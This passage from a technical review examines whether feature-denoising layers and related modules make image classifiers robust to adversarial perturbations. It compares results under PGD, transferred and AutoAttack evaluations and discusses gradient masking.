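where the sum covers the same positions as the filter. The functions θ and φ are two learned 1×1 convolutions, called embeddings, and d is the number of channels they compare. The weights for each position add up to 1, so the filter computes a true weighted average.

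The embeddings determine which positions count as similar. Without them, non-local softmax filtering would turn the row 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 into about 0.6, 0.6, 3.0, 0.6, 0.6. The central activation barely changes because its dot product is 9 with itself and 0 with the others, which puts 99.95% of the weight on its own value. If the embeddings instead exclude this channel and keep only channels that are identical at all five positions, every weight is one-fifth and the filter flattens the whole row to 0.6. This may be why Xie and colleagues found the embeddings essential for the softmax version.

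The dot-product version needs no embeddings. For non-local means it sets

$$f(x_i,x_j)=x_i^\top x_j,\qquad C(x)=N,$$

where N is the number of positions. Its weights don't generally add up to 1, so it is not strictly an average. On the row of five, it even raises the false activation from 3 to 5.4. Xie and colleagues nevertheless saw it suppress noise in real feature maps, and rearranging the formula suggests why:

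$$y_i = \left(\frac1N\sum_{j\in\mathcal L} x_j x_j^\top\right)x_i .$$

The matrix in brackets measures how strongly each pair of channels is active together across the image. Multiplying by it strengthens combinations of channels that are common in the image relative to rare ones. Suppose an object raises channel A to 2 at 50 of 100 positions, and an attack raises channel B to 2 at one other position. If all other activations are zero, the matrix multiplies channel A by 2 and channel B by 0.04, so the real activations become 4 and the false one becomes 0.08. But if the attack activated channel B at 50 positions, the filter would amplify the false activations as much as the real ones. Non-local filtering can therefore suppress rare patterns, whether they are real or false.

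### The relation to self-attention

The softmax version of non-local means is a form of the self-attention used in transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, defines attention as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The rows of Q, K and V are called queries, keys and values. Each query is compared with every key, and softmax turns the results into weights for averaging the values. The denoising filter is the case where the queries come from θ(x), the keys from φ(x) and the values from x itself, with $d_k = d$. Wang and colleagues had already shown this equivalence for their non-local block, which they designed to connect distant parts of a video.

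The main difference is that self-attention and the block of Wang and colleagues normally apply a learned matrix to the features to get the values they average. Xie and colleagues average the features directly, so each filtered channel still corresponds to one input channel. For fixed averaging weights, applying a matrix before averaging gives the same result as applying it afterwards, so the 1×1 convolution that follows can replace the missing matrix. The whole softmax block is therefore close to an ordinary self-attention layer with a residual connection. Nothing in its formula is specific to adversarial noise, so any special ability to remove such noise has to come from training.

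### Position and cost in a ResNet-152

Xie and colleagues mainly use ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers. After an initial convolution and pooling step, it has four stages, named res2 to res5, with 3, 8, 36 and 3 residual blocks. One denoising block follows the last residual block of each stage. For a 224×224 image, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) gives these sizes for the feature maps:

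| Denoising block after | Positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| res2 | 56×56 | 256 |
| res3 | 28×28 | 512 |
| res4 | 14×14 | 1,024 |
| res5 | 7×7 | 2,048 |

A 1×1 convolution that keeps the number of channels c unchanged has c² weights. Across the four blocks, these convolutions have about 5.6 million weights, three-quarters of them in the last block. The softmax version also uses θ and φ. In Facebook's code, each halves the number of channels, so together they add another c² weights per block. For comparison, a standard ResNet-152 has 60.2 million parameters, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

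The computation also depends on the number of positions. Softmax non-local means compares every position with every other, which gives 3,136², or about 9.8 million, pairs after res2. The next table gives the total computation for four blocks, calculated from these sizes and the operations in the code. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the unmodified network needs about 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image.

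| Filter | Added parameters | Added multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 mean | 5.6 million (9%) | 0.8 billion (7%) |
| Non-local, dot product | 5.6 million (9%) | 1.7 billion (15%) |
| Non-local, softmax | 11.1 million (19%) | 6.0 billion (53%) |

About 70% of the softmax version's extra computation is in the block after res2, although that block has few parameters. The dot-product version needs less computation because the code uses the rearranged formula when there are at least as many positions as channels. After res2, the code builds a 256×256 matrix of channels instead of a 3,136×3,136 matrix of positions. The softmax version can't use this shortcut because it has to transform every pairwise similarity before averaging.

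Xie and colleagues also built a version with a denoising block after each of the 50 residual blocks. They kept the computation manageable with a technique from Wang and colleagues, which uses 2×2 max pooling to shrink the feature map that supplies the $x_j$, so that each position is compared with only a quarter as many others.

### Filtering pixels instead

A simpler idea is to denoise the image before it enters the network. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tried several ways to do this. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variation minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs a smooth image from them. Image quilting rebuilds the image from a database of a million small patches of clean photographs.

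Pixel filters act before the network amplifies the perturbation, but the network can still amplify whatever they miss. Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels. At a budget of 16 levels, it removed more than 60% of the average pixel error, yet the perturbation near the network's output was almost as large as without denoising. They then trained the denoiser to restore the network's final scores instead. This left far less perturbation near the output, even though the denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones, so a clean-looking image is evidently neither sufficient nor necessary for clean features. The second denoiser still changes only pixels, whereas a denoising block filters the features directly and can do so at several depths.

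The two approaches also differ in how they treat gradients. Guo and colleagues wanted transformations that were random and hard to differentiate, so that attackers could not easily compute gradients through them. They expected median filtering of pixels to be a weak defence because gradients can pass through it. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0% by approximating the missing gradients. Denoising blocks are differentiable by design, which lets the network learn to use them during adversarial training but also leaves them open to white-box PGD.

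## Do denoising layers protect a network trained only on clean images?

Denoising layers probably don't protect a network trained only on clean images against a white-box attack, though few people have tested this directly. Xie and colleagues trained denoising networks on clean ImageNet photographs, but they report only how these networks perform on clean photographs, not under attack. An ordinary ResNet-152 classified 78.91% of the clean photographs correctly. Adding four denoising blocks changed this by between −0.12 percentage points (median filter) and +0.17 points (non-local softmax filter). Blocks with the 1×1 convolution but no filter added 0.15 points, so the filters made no clear difference to clean accuracy.

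"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" suggests that denoising blocks have a special advantage against attacks, because feature noise appears only when an image has been attacked. But if so, when a network is trained only on clean images, its training includes none of the noise that the blocks are supposed to remove.

Xie and colleagues' remark that denoising features "in itself is not sufficient" is about the design of the denoising block, not about training only on clean images. They made it after an experiment in which they removed the 1×1 convolution or the added input from the blocks of adversarially trained networks.

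### Attacks on networks with filtered features

*Enhancing Intrinsic Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pyramid Decoder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to the missing test. Li, Ding and colleagues added Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks to a 101-layer residual network for MNIST and attacked it using forty-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, or 30% of the full brightness range. Accuracy was 5.72% under white-box attack and 62.39% on adversarial examples transferred from a small fully connected network.

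Li and colleagues do not state explicitly how they trained this network. But an ordinary ResNet-101 that they trained adversarially kept 76% accuracy under 100-step PGD with the same budget, so the network that scored 5.72% very probably had no adversarial training. They give no result for an ordinary network under the forty-step attack, but the blocks could have added at most 5.72 points, even if that network's accuracy were zero.

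Their own design combines similar filters with a module that restores the image and a function that limits the scores. They trained it on images with random noise. Its accuracy was 25.55% under the same forty-step attack, but 0% under an attack with 100 steps, each ten times as large.

On SVHN, this design appears to do much better, but the results are weak evidence that it works because they show several signs of gradient masking. Without adversarial training, two versions kept 44% and 80% accuracy under PGD at 8/256, compared with 36% for each of the corresponding ordinary networks after adversarial training. However, a single-step attack reduced the accuracy of both versions exactly as much as forty-step PGD did. Li and colleagues also report that some attacks on these networks failed and returned many images unchanged. With adversarial training added, the second version kept 78% accuracy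 under white-box PGD but only 62% on examples transferred from an undefended network.

In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) ran a clearer test with a simpler filter. They blurred each feature map from the first layer of a small traffic-sign classifier, which they trained without adversarial examples. The blurred maps replaced the originals, whereas a denoising block adds the two together.

The main concern was an attack that puts black and white stickers on stop signs. Stickers designed for the unfiltered network fooled it on 90% of 40 photographs. A 5×5 blur reduced that rate to 67.5% when applied to the image and to 17.5% when applied to the feature maps. Blurring the feature maps also reduced accuracy on clean stop signs from 100% to 87.5%.

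The filter protected the network less when the attacker knew about it. Against a network that learned its own 5×5 filter, white-box sticker attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time with the attacker's best choice of target class. Restricting the attack to smooth patterns, which a blur removes less effectively, raised the success rate to 75%. A training penalty on differences between neighbouring activations, with no added filter, held up better and limited the adapted sticker attack to 20%.

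Raju and Lipasti then let the attacker change every pixel by up to 8/255. Ten-step PGD succeeded on 100% of images against the unfiltered network, every filtered version and the networks trained with penalties. They explain that their defences rely on the disturbance being local. A sticker produces a spike that differs from its surroundings, while PGD can alter the whole image.

This is good evidence against a plain blur, but the network was small and the filter much simpler than non-local means. Raju and Lipasti note that it is unclear how much robustness Xie and colleagues' denoising operation provides alone. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) placed denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct clean data from a noisy version, between a classifier's layers. Their work does not settle the question either, because they also trained the whole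 system on adversarial examples.

### How an attack passes through a filter

Attackers can compute gradients through a differentiable filter, which is also a general reason to expect failure. Gu and Rigazio (2014) made this point in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, soon after adversarial examples were discovered. They trained an autoencoder to turn attacked MNIST digits back into clean ones. It corrected at least 90% of the errors caused by existing adversarial examples, including those made for other classifiers.

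They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together. The combination was easier to attack than the classifier alone, requiring only 40–59% of the average distortion. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had weaknesses of its own because it was trained without regard to classification.

A simple calculation shows what kind of perturbation survives a mean filter. Suppose an attack changes the activations in a row by cos(ωi) at position i, where ω sets how quickly the change varies along the row. Away from the ends of the row, a mean over three neighbours multiplies this pattern by

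$$\frac{1+2\cos\omega}{3}.$$

The factor is zero for a pattern that repeats every three positions, so the filter removes that pattern. A change that is the same everywhere has ω = 0 and a factor of 1, so it passes through intact. A median filter also passes a uniform change, because adding 1 to every activation adds 1 to the median. Non-local softmax filtering does too if its weights stay the same, since they sum to 1.

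The attacker controls pixels rather than activations, but PGD can find pixel changes that alter the features smoothly. The gradient through the filter is small for patterns that the filter suppresses and larger for those it passes, so PGD moves towards changes that still affect the scores.

The denoising block also adds the unfiltered features back. If its 1×1 convolution multiplies a channel by w, the block as a whole multiplies the pattern by

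$$1+w\,\frac{1+2\cos\omega}{3}.$$

With w = 1, a uniform change doubles in size, while a pattern that repeats every three positions keeps its original size, even though the filter alone would remove it completely. Later layers could learn to use this difference, but clean training does not particularly encourage that. The loss depends only on clean images, so training adjusts the block to help with those.

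This argument shows how an attack can get through, but a filter might still force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. Only tests can establish whether it does, and the best-documented ones are of a filter applied to images.

### The guided denoiser

Liao and colleagues trained the guided denoiser, a pixel denoiser, to restore the classifier's scores. Its training set contained 210,000 adversarial images, which gave it an advantage over a denoising block trained only on clean images. However, Liao and colleagues prepared these images in advance, so this was not adversarial training.

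Liao and colleagues found that their earlier denoiser, which restored pixels, barely helped. When attacks could change each pixel by up to four brightness levels, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 14.5% to 20.0%, but at 16 levels accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. Their guided denoiser raised accuracy to 75.2% at four levels and 69.2% at 16, close to the 76.2% on clean images. A version of it won a 2017 competition with 107 teams.

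In some of the tests that the paper calls white-box, the attacker knew only the classifier and ignored the denoiser. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that such attacks should be called "oblivious". *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) explains why this test is too weak. Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Even a black-box attacker may know that a defence exists.

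Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks always produced the chosen wrong class. PGD needed no adaptation because the denoiser was differentiable and had no random components. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) also reduced its accuracy from 75% to 0%, with a budget of only 2/255.

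The competition-winning version also failed a harder black-box test. Xie and colleagues attacked it with the five best attack programs from the same competition and counted an image as correct only if it survived all five. Accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most damaging programs. The attack budget of 32 levels was twice the one used to train the denoiser, but an adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising blocks, also trained at 16 levels, kept 43.1% accuracy.

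The guided denoiser's failure shows that a denoiser can look almost perfect against attacks that ignore it, yet give no protection once the attacker computes gradients through it. This one filters pixels, so its failure does not prove that denoising blocks inside a network fail too, but they could easily fail in the same way.

### Removing most of a perturbation

Even a filter that removed most of a perturbation might not protect the network. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this by assuming that the defender knew the perturbation exactly. They deleted part of it and added the rest to the clean image, so the image lost no real detail. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-152 with about 79% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs.

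With a budget of eight levels, the single-step attack reduced accuracy to 11%. When Niu and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the perturbation, accuracy rose only to 17%. Deleting half made almost no difference at budgets of four or eight levels. At one level, deleting 80% helped more, but accuracy remained nearly 30 points below the clean figure.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples makes this less surprising. If each pixel's change adds a small amount to a wrong score, the remaining fifth of an eight-level perturbation should have roughly the effect of a full perturbation of 1.6 levels. In a separate test, Niu and colleagues found that single-step attacks of one and two levels reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 16.4% and 11.0%. A perturbation shrunk by 80% is therefore still more than large enough to fool the network.

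Deleting a single frequency band did not work either. Niu and colleagues split PGD perturbations into four bands, from broad shapes to fine detail. At budgets of four and eight levels, accuracy was at most 3% whichever band they deleted. It reached 70% only when they deleted both high- and low-frequency bands. A blur mainly removes high frequencies, so this result also counts against simple smoothing.

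A repeat of the experiment used the features of a separate autoencoder, where deleting 75% of the difference caused by PGD raised accuracy to only about 48%. This is closer to feature denoising, but the features did not come from the classifier's own layers, and the deletion was random, whereas a learned filter might remove the most harmful part first. On the other hand, these experiments may overstate the protection, because the attacks were not adapted to the deletion and a real denoiser would also damage some of the image.

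Niu and colleagues nevertheless proposed their own denoiser, which compresses high- and low-frequency features separately before rebuilding the image. At four levels, its accuracy was 59.0% in their main comparison and 58.7% under a targeted PGD attack with full access to it. Full access made suspiciously little difference. The denoiser uses tanh, which limits values to between −1 and 1, and noise during training pushes most outputs towards those limits. At an output of 0.99, the slope of tanh is only about 0.02, so little gradient gets through. Gradient masking could therefore explain much of the apparent robustness, although the targeted attack was also easier to resist than an untargeted one.

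### The claim that autoencoders are robust

*Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) argues the opposite, that autoencoders are inherently robust and that this robustness does not depend on gradient masking. The experiments placed an autoencoder, trained only to reconstruct images, in front of a classifier. White-box attacks used gradients through both networks. The transferred attack used adversarial examples from a separate network with the same structure as the one tested. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

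| Dataset | Test | Classifier alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | 98.23 | 98.33 |
| MNIST | White-box PGD, 20/255 | 30.63 | 71.24 |
| MNIST | White-box PGD, 80/255 | 0.00 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 89.67 | 88.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box PGD, 5/255 | 2.58 | 5.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box PGD, 10/255 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transferred PGD, 10/255 | 18.28 | 44.91 |

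The autoencoder also helped against transferred examples, which do not need the defended network's gradients. This is the main argument against gradient masking, but transferred examples are much easier to resist than white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, white-box PGD at 10/255 still found adversarial examples for almost every image, so there was little robustness for gradient masking to explain.

The large MNIST gain at 20/255 conflicts with Gu and Rigazio's finding that an autoencoder made their digit classifiers easier to attack. The two studies used different networks and trained their autoencoders differently, so the effect may depend on these details. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* also acknowledges that smaller gradients may have contributed to the white-box results on MNIST. The gain almost disappears at 80/255, which is close to the budget of 0.3 that Li and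 colleagues used.

A second experiment, in which one set of MNIST features was trained both to classify digits and to reconstruct them, gives a possible reason for the gain at small budgets. With more emphasis on reconstruction, accuracy under PGD at 20/255 rose from 28.78% to as much as 49.51%. The proposed explanation is that reconstruction favours features that are less closely tied to the class and therefore harder to exploit. The best of these networks still had only 4.89% accuracy at 50/255. A denoising block trained only to help classify clean images would not get this benefit, because its loss has no reconstruction term.

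## What do denoising layers add to adversarial training?

Denoising blocks raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network by about three percentage points under the kind of attack used in training. Under untargeted attacks, the difference was about one point or less and could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the gain was half a point under AutoAttack.

### The ImageNet experiment

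Xie and colleagues trained their networks only on attacked photographs. For each batch, 30 steps of PGD pushed every photograph towards a randomly chosen wrong class, within an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness levels. PGD started from the clean photograph in a fifth of the batches and from a random point within the budget in the rest. Training took about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, and a plain ResNet-152 took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

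The main test used the same kind of attack on 50,000 new photographs. The attacker picked a random wrong class for each photograph and ran PGD towards it for 10 to 2,000 steps. Any wrong prediction counted as an error, even if it wasn't the class the attacker had chosen. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarial logit pairing | 27.9 | – |
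| ResNet-101, adversarial training | 49.7 | – |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training and four denoising blocks | 55.7 | 42.6 |

The headline result was a rise from 27.9%, achieved by an earlier method called adversarial logit pairing, to 55.7%. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give a clean photograph and its attacked version similar scores. The denoising blocks account for only 3.2 points of the 27.8-point improvement. The other 24.6 points are the difference between the earlier method and the plain ResNet-152. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems differ in architecture and implementation, and that other researchers dispute the earlier method's robustness.

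The denoising blocks gave about the same gain, 3.4 points, when the attack ran for 2,000 steps. Going beyond 1,000 steps made little difference, so running the same attack even longer would probably not have changed the result much.

### Filtering or extra capacity?

Denoising blocks add parameters as well as filters, and a larger network might be more robust simply because of its size. Xie and colleagues therefore trained two control networks, one with four blocks that kept the 1×1 convolution but had no filter, and one with four extra ordinary residual blocks. Under PGD attacks of up to 100 steps, every type of filter gave higher accuracy than either control. The blocks without a filter had the same number of parameters as those with a mean, median or dot-product filter, so extra parameters cannot explain the whole gain. The softmax version of non-local means was the most accurate, but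 only marginally better than the dot-product version.

The filter also needed the rest of the block. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% at 10 attack steps and from 45.5% to 36.8% at 100. The plain ResNet-152, which has no filter, kept 39.2% accuracy even after 2,000 steps, so filtering without this convolution was evidently worse than not filtering. Without the skip connection that adds the block's input back, the training loss never decreased and the network was unusable.

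The blocks also improved accuracy on clean photographs. Adversarial training reduced the plain ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 78.91% to 62.32%, while the adversarially trained network with denoising blocks reached 65.30%. This three-point gain is almost as large as the gain under attack, so it is unclear how much the blocks improved robustness in particular.

One way to separate the two effects is to divide accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Under a 10-step attack, this ratio is 84.2% for the plain network and 85.3% with denoising blocks. Under a 2,000-step attack, it is 62.9% and 65.2%. If the blocks had raised clean accuracy but left these ratios unchanged, accuracy under attack would have risen by 2.5 points at 10 steps and 1.9 at 2,000. More than half of the gain in accuracy under attack may therefore come from a network that learns better under adversarial training in general,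 rather than from the removal of adversarial noise.

### Black-box tests and the 2018 competition

Xie and colleagues also ran the black-box test that the guided denoiser had failed. In this test, a network has to withstand five attack programs that can change each pixel by up to 32 levels.

| Blocks added to the adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1 |
| Four, 1×1 convolution only | 44.1 |
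| Four, mean, median or bilateral filter | 43.6–44.4 |
| Four, non-local, dot product | 46.2 |
| Four, non-local, softmax | 46.4 |
| One after every residual block, non-local, softmax | 49.5 |

Filters that covered only a small neighbourhood were no better than the 1×1 convolution alone. The non-local filters did a little over two points better than that control, so combining information from distant parts of the image seems to have helped. The 49.5% result is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues did not test an equally deep control without filters.

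A network based on their method then won the defence track of a 2018 competition, which used the same budget and 48 attacks that the defenders had not seen. Its accuracy was 50.6%, against 40.8% for the runner-up and under 10% for every other team. The winner combined adversarial training, a different architecture (ResNeXt-101) and a non-local block after every residual block, so its lead does not measure the effect of the non-local blocks alone.

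Under a white-box attack of 100 PGD steps with a budget of 16 levels, the winner had 40.4% accuracy, about five points less than the ResNet-152 with only four denoising blocks. The training settings also differed slightly, so the extra blocks may not be the cause of the gap.

### Why random targets are an easy test

All the white-box results so far come from attacks with random targets, which are easy to resist when there are 1,000 classes. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog a score of 12 for the correct breed, 10 for a similar breed and about 0 for most other classes. If an attacker can change the difference between any two scores by up to 5, an untargeted attack succeeds by raising the similar breed above the correct one. A random target has only a 1 in 999 chance of being that breed. It is usually an unrelated class, such as a teapot, which starts about 12 points behind, so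 the attack fails.

With ten classes, a random target would be the easiest wrong class one time in nine. An ImageNet attack aimed at a distant target may cause some other error along the way, but it isn't designed to. Xie and colleagues trained their networks only against random targets, so the networks rarely faced attacks aimed at the easiest wrong class.

Targeted attacks can be very strong if they try every wrong class. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) targeted each one in turn and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. This reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues to 44.03%, close to the 44.04% that AutoAttack later found.

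### The untargeted test

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested denoising networks with an untargeted attack. Each step adjusted the image to raise the highest score among the wrong classes relative to the correct class's score, so the attack could switch to another wrong class whenever that became easier. They ran it for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Because this took so much computation, they tested only 1,000 photographs.

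The table shows their results in per cent. The last column is the share of photographs for which a separate random-target attack produced the chosen class. It excludes other errors, so it can't be converted into the accuracy that Xie and colleagues measured.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Random-target success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
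| 16/255 | Adversarial training and denoising | 66.8 | 7.5 | 38.0 |
| 16/255 | Local linearity | 51.2 | 6.1 | 43.8 |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training and denoising | 69.7 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| 4/255 | Local linearity | 72.7 | 47.0 | 0.4 |

Qin and colleagues attacked Xie and colleagues' published networks with perturbations of up to 16/255. The denoising network's accuracy was 7.5%, down from 42.6% in the original 2,000-step test. Different step sizes and the 20 restarts may explain part of the drop, but the choice of target is probably the main reason. At 4/255, the random-target attack almost never produced its chosen class, while the untargeted attack reduced the plain network's accuracy from 69.2% to 39.7%.

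For the 4/255 test, Qin and colleagues trained their own versions of both networks with 30-step attacks and replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape. The denoising network was slightly less accurate under attack than the plain one, and its advantage on clean photographs shrank to half a point. Denoising blocks may help more when adversarial training is harder, as it is at 16/255, but the change of activation function could also have affected the results.

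The gaps in accuracy under attack are 12 of the 1,000 photographs at 16/255 and eight at 4/255. If the samples are treated as independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.1 and 2.2 points, so neither is clear evidence of an effect. The test is also too small to rule out a gain of two or three points at 4/255.

The smaller budget, which RobustBench also uses, is probably more meaningful. At 16/255, an attack on a photograph of a bobsled erased the kerb beside it and added faint shapes of other objects to the white background. Qin and colleagues suggest that such large changes no longer count as imperceptible.

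Even the accuracies measured under untargeted attack may be too high. Qin and colleagues did not run attacks aimed at every wrong class on ImageNet, because that could take several days on 50 graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, aiming at every wrong class reduced one adversarially trained network's accuracy from 55.26% to 49.79%.

### A larger gain from the training loss

The most robust network at 4/255 had no denoising blocks. Qin and colleagues had trained it with a local linearity penalty, which discourages the loss from curving sharply near an image. They start from the bound

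$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)| \le |\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x),$$

where L is the loss and γ is the largest error that a straight-line approximation of it makes within the budget. During training, two gradient steps search for the perturbation with the largest error. The penalty then reduces both that error and the change in loss that the gradient predicts for the same perturbation. If the loss is nearly linear, its gradient is a good guide to the worst perturbation, so gradient masking is less likely.

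This network had 47.0% accuracy at 4/255, 7.3 points more than adversarial training alone and 8.1 more than adversarial training with denoising. It trained in seven hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware. Without the gradient term, accuracy fell to 41.3%, so most of the advantage required both terms. The penalty did not help at 16/255, where accuracy under attack was 6.1% and clean accuracy fell to 51.2%.

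### Replacing convolutions with local attention

A more extensive change to the architecture did improve results under untargeted attack. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Local Relation Networks for Image Recognition*, replaced the spatial convolutions of a residual network with a layer similar to self-attention. Instead of using the same filter everywhere, this local relation layer computes new weights for each position i from the features around it:

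$$w_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(-(q_i-k_j)^2+g(j-i)\right).$$

Here j runs over a 7×7 neighbourhood, and q and k are single numbers that the layer computes from the features at each position. The first term gives more weight to positions where these numbers match, and the learned function g adds a preference for certain relative positions. The layer then averages the features using these weights. It is close to the softmax bilateral filter of Xie and colleagues, but it replaces convolutions throughout the network, whereas their blocks leave the existing convolutions in place.

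Hu and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet with 16-step random-target PGD, then attacked them with random-target and untargeted PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | Random target | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 14.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.0 | 43.0 | 22.5 |
| Local relation network, 26 layers | 52.1 | 44.2 | 26.8 |

The local relation network needed about as much computation as ResNet-26 and had slightly fewer parameters. It was 6.3 points more accurate than ResNet-26 under attacks with random targets and 12.4 points more accurate under untargeted attacks. Part of this advantage comes from better overall classification, since its clean accuracy was also 7.2 points higher. ResNet-50 is a better comparison because its clean accuracy was almost the same as the local relation network's. The local relation network was still 4.3 points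 more accurate under untargeted attacks, although ResNet-50 needs over 60% more computation.

An attention-like layer can therefore help beyond the random-target test, but the evidence is limited. Hu and colleagues took their attack settings from earlier work without stating the budget, and they did not use restarts or AutoAttack. They attribute the benefit to how the layer combines small visual elements into larger ones, and their results don't show that it comes from removing noise.

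### Denoising blocks under AutoAttack

The ImageNet experiments with denoising blocks predate AutoAttack, and there seems to be no published AutoAttack result for those networks. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, 2023) partly fills this gap with a later CIFAR-10 comparison, which tested feature denoising in an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a much smaller network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

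| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.02 | 48.22 | 46.37 | 44.11 |
| Adversarial training and denoising | 85.14 | 48.54 | 46.70 | 44.57 |

The gain was between 0.3 and 0.5 points under all three attacks. It persisted under AutoAttack, so these results show no sign that the blocks merely mask gradients. But 0.46 points is only 46 of the 10,000 test images, and repeating the training could easily change the result by that much.

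### Later feature-level modules

Most later modules are designed to identify which activations an attack exploits, then weaken or correct them. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these modules in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the same setting as Kim.

| Module | Effect on the features | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
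|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| CAS | Suppresses vulnerable channels | 50.02 | 43.40 |
| CIFS | Suppresses channels by estimated importance | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| FSR | Separates vulnerable activations and corrects them | 51.45 | 45.92 |
| FPCM | Rebalances coarse and fine detail | 49.92 | 46.14 |
| EMFF | Combines layers according to their uncertainty | 51.04 | 45.84 |
| FTA2C | Corrects features and aligns them with clean ones | 52.03 | 45.42 |
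| A3 | Rescales channels | 58.66 | 47.28 |

Every module improved accuracy under PGD, but CAS and CIFS made the network less robust under AutoAttack. Of the other modules, all except FPCM improved accuracy less under AutoAttack than under PGD.

Kim, who developed FSR, reported accuracies under AutoAttack of 44.23% for CAS and 46.41% for FSR. These differ from Gonçalves and colleagues' results by 0.8 and 0.5 points respectively, so Kim's 0.46-point gain from denoising is within the range by which two studies of the same method disagree.

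The measured benefit of a module also depends on when in training the network is tested. *CIFS* (2021) reports that adding its module to a ResNet-18 improved AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training. The advantage largely disappeared when each network was tested at its most robust point under 100-step PGD, and in a larger network the plain version was better. Adversarial training often overfits late in training, so a module can look helpful at the end because it slows overfitting, even if stopping earlier would work as well.

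A3, the module that Gonçalves and colleagues designed, shows how much of a gain can depend on the attack. It selects some channels and computes a factor f from their share of the total activation:

$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)},$$

where $s_1$ is the total size of all activations and $s_2$ the total in the selected channels. At test time, the module multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the selected channels hold 500 out of a total of 1,000, f is about 0.90, so A3 reduces them to a tenth of their size and leaves the others at nine-tenths. During training, it also produces an amplified version of the features. Extra loss terms encourage the network to predict better from the weakened version than from the amplified one.

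A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module switched off, and measured 51.56% accuracy under PGD and 46.72% under AutoAttack. Switching the module on added 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. Most of the AutoAttack gain, which is the more reliable of the two, remained without any rescaling at test time, so it probably came from how the module and its extra losses changed training.

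*Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) introduces a module that adjusts the mean and standard deviation of the features, with a set amount of noise. The paper reports that adding it to several adversarially trained networks improved accuracy under nearly all of the optimisation-based attacks tried. If the noise is random at test time, those results may overstate the robustness.

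*FGAA* (Kuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain in accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, from 56.20% to 62.68%. Its module learns how strongly each activation supports each class, then multiplies the activations by the weights for the class it predicts. But in the paper's own adaptive tests, an attack aimed at the first of two such modules reduced accuracy to 38.48%, so the network's true robust accuracy can't be higher than that.

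Another of their tests shows clear signs of gradient masking. When PGD attacked only the network's final output, accuracy rose from 86.19% on clean images to about 92%. The AutoAttack figure for the network without the module is also doubtful, because Carlini and Wagner's attack alone had reduced that network's accuracy to 46.78%.

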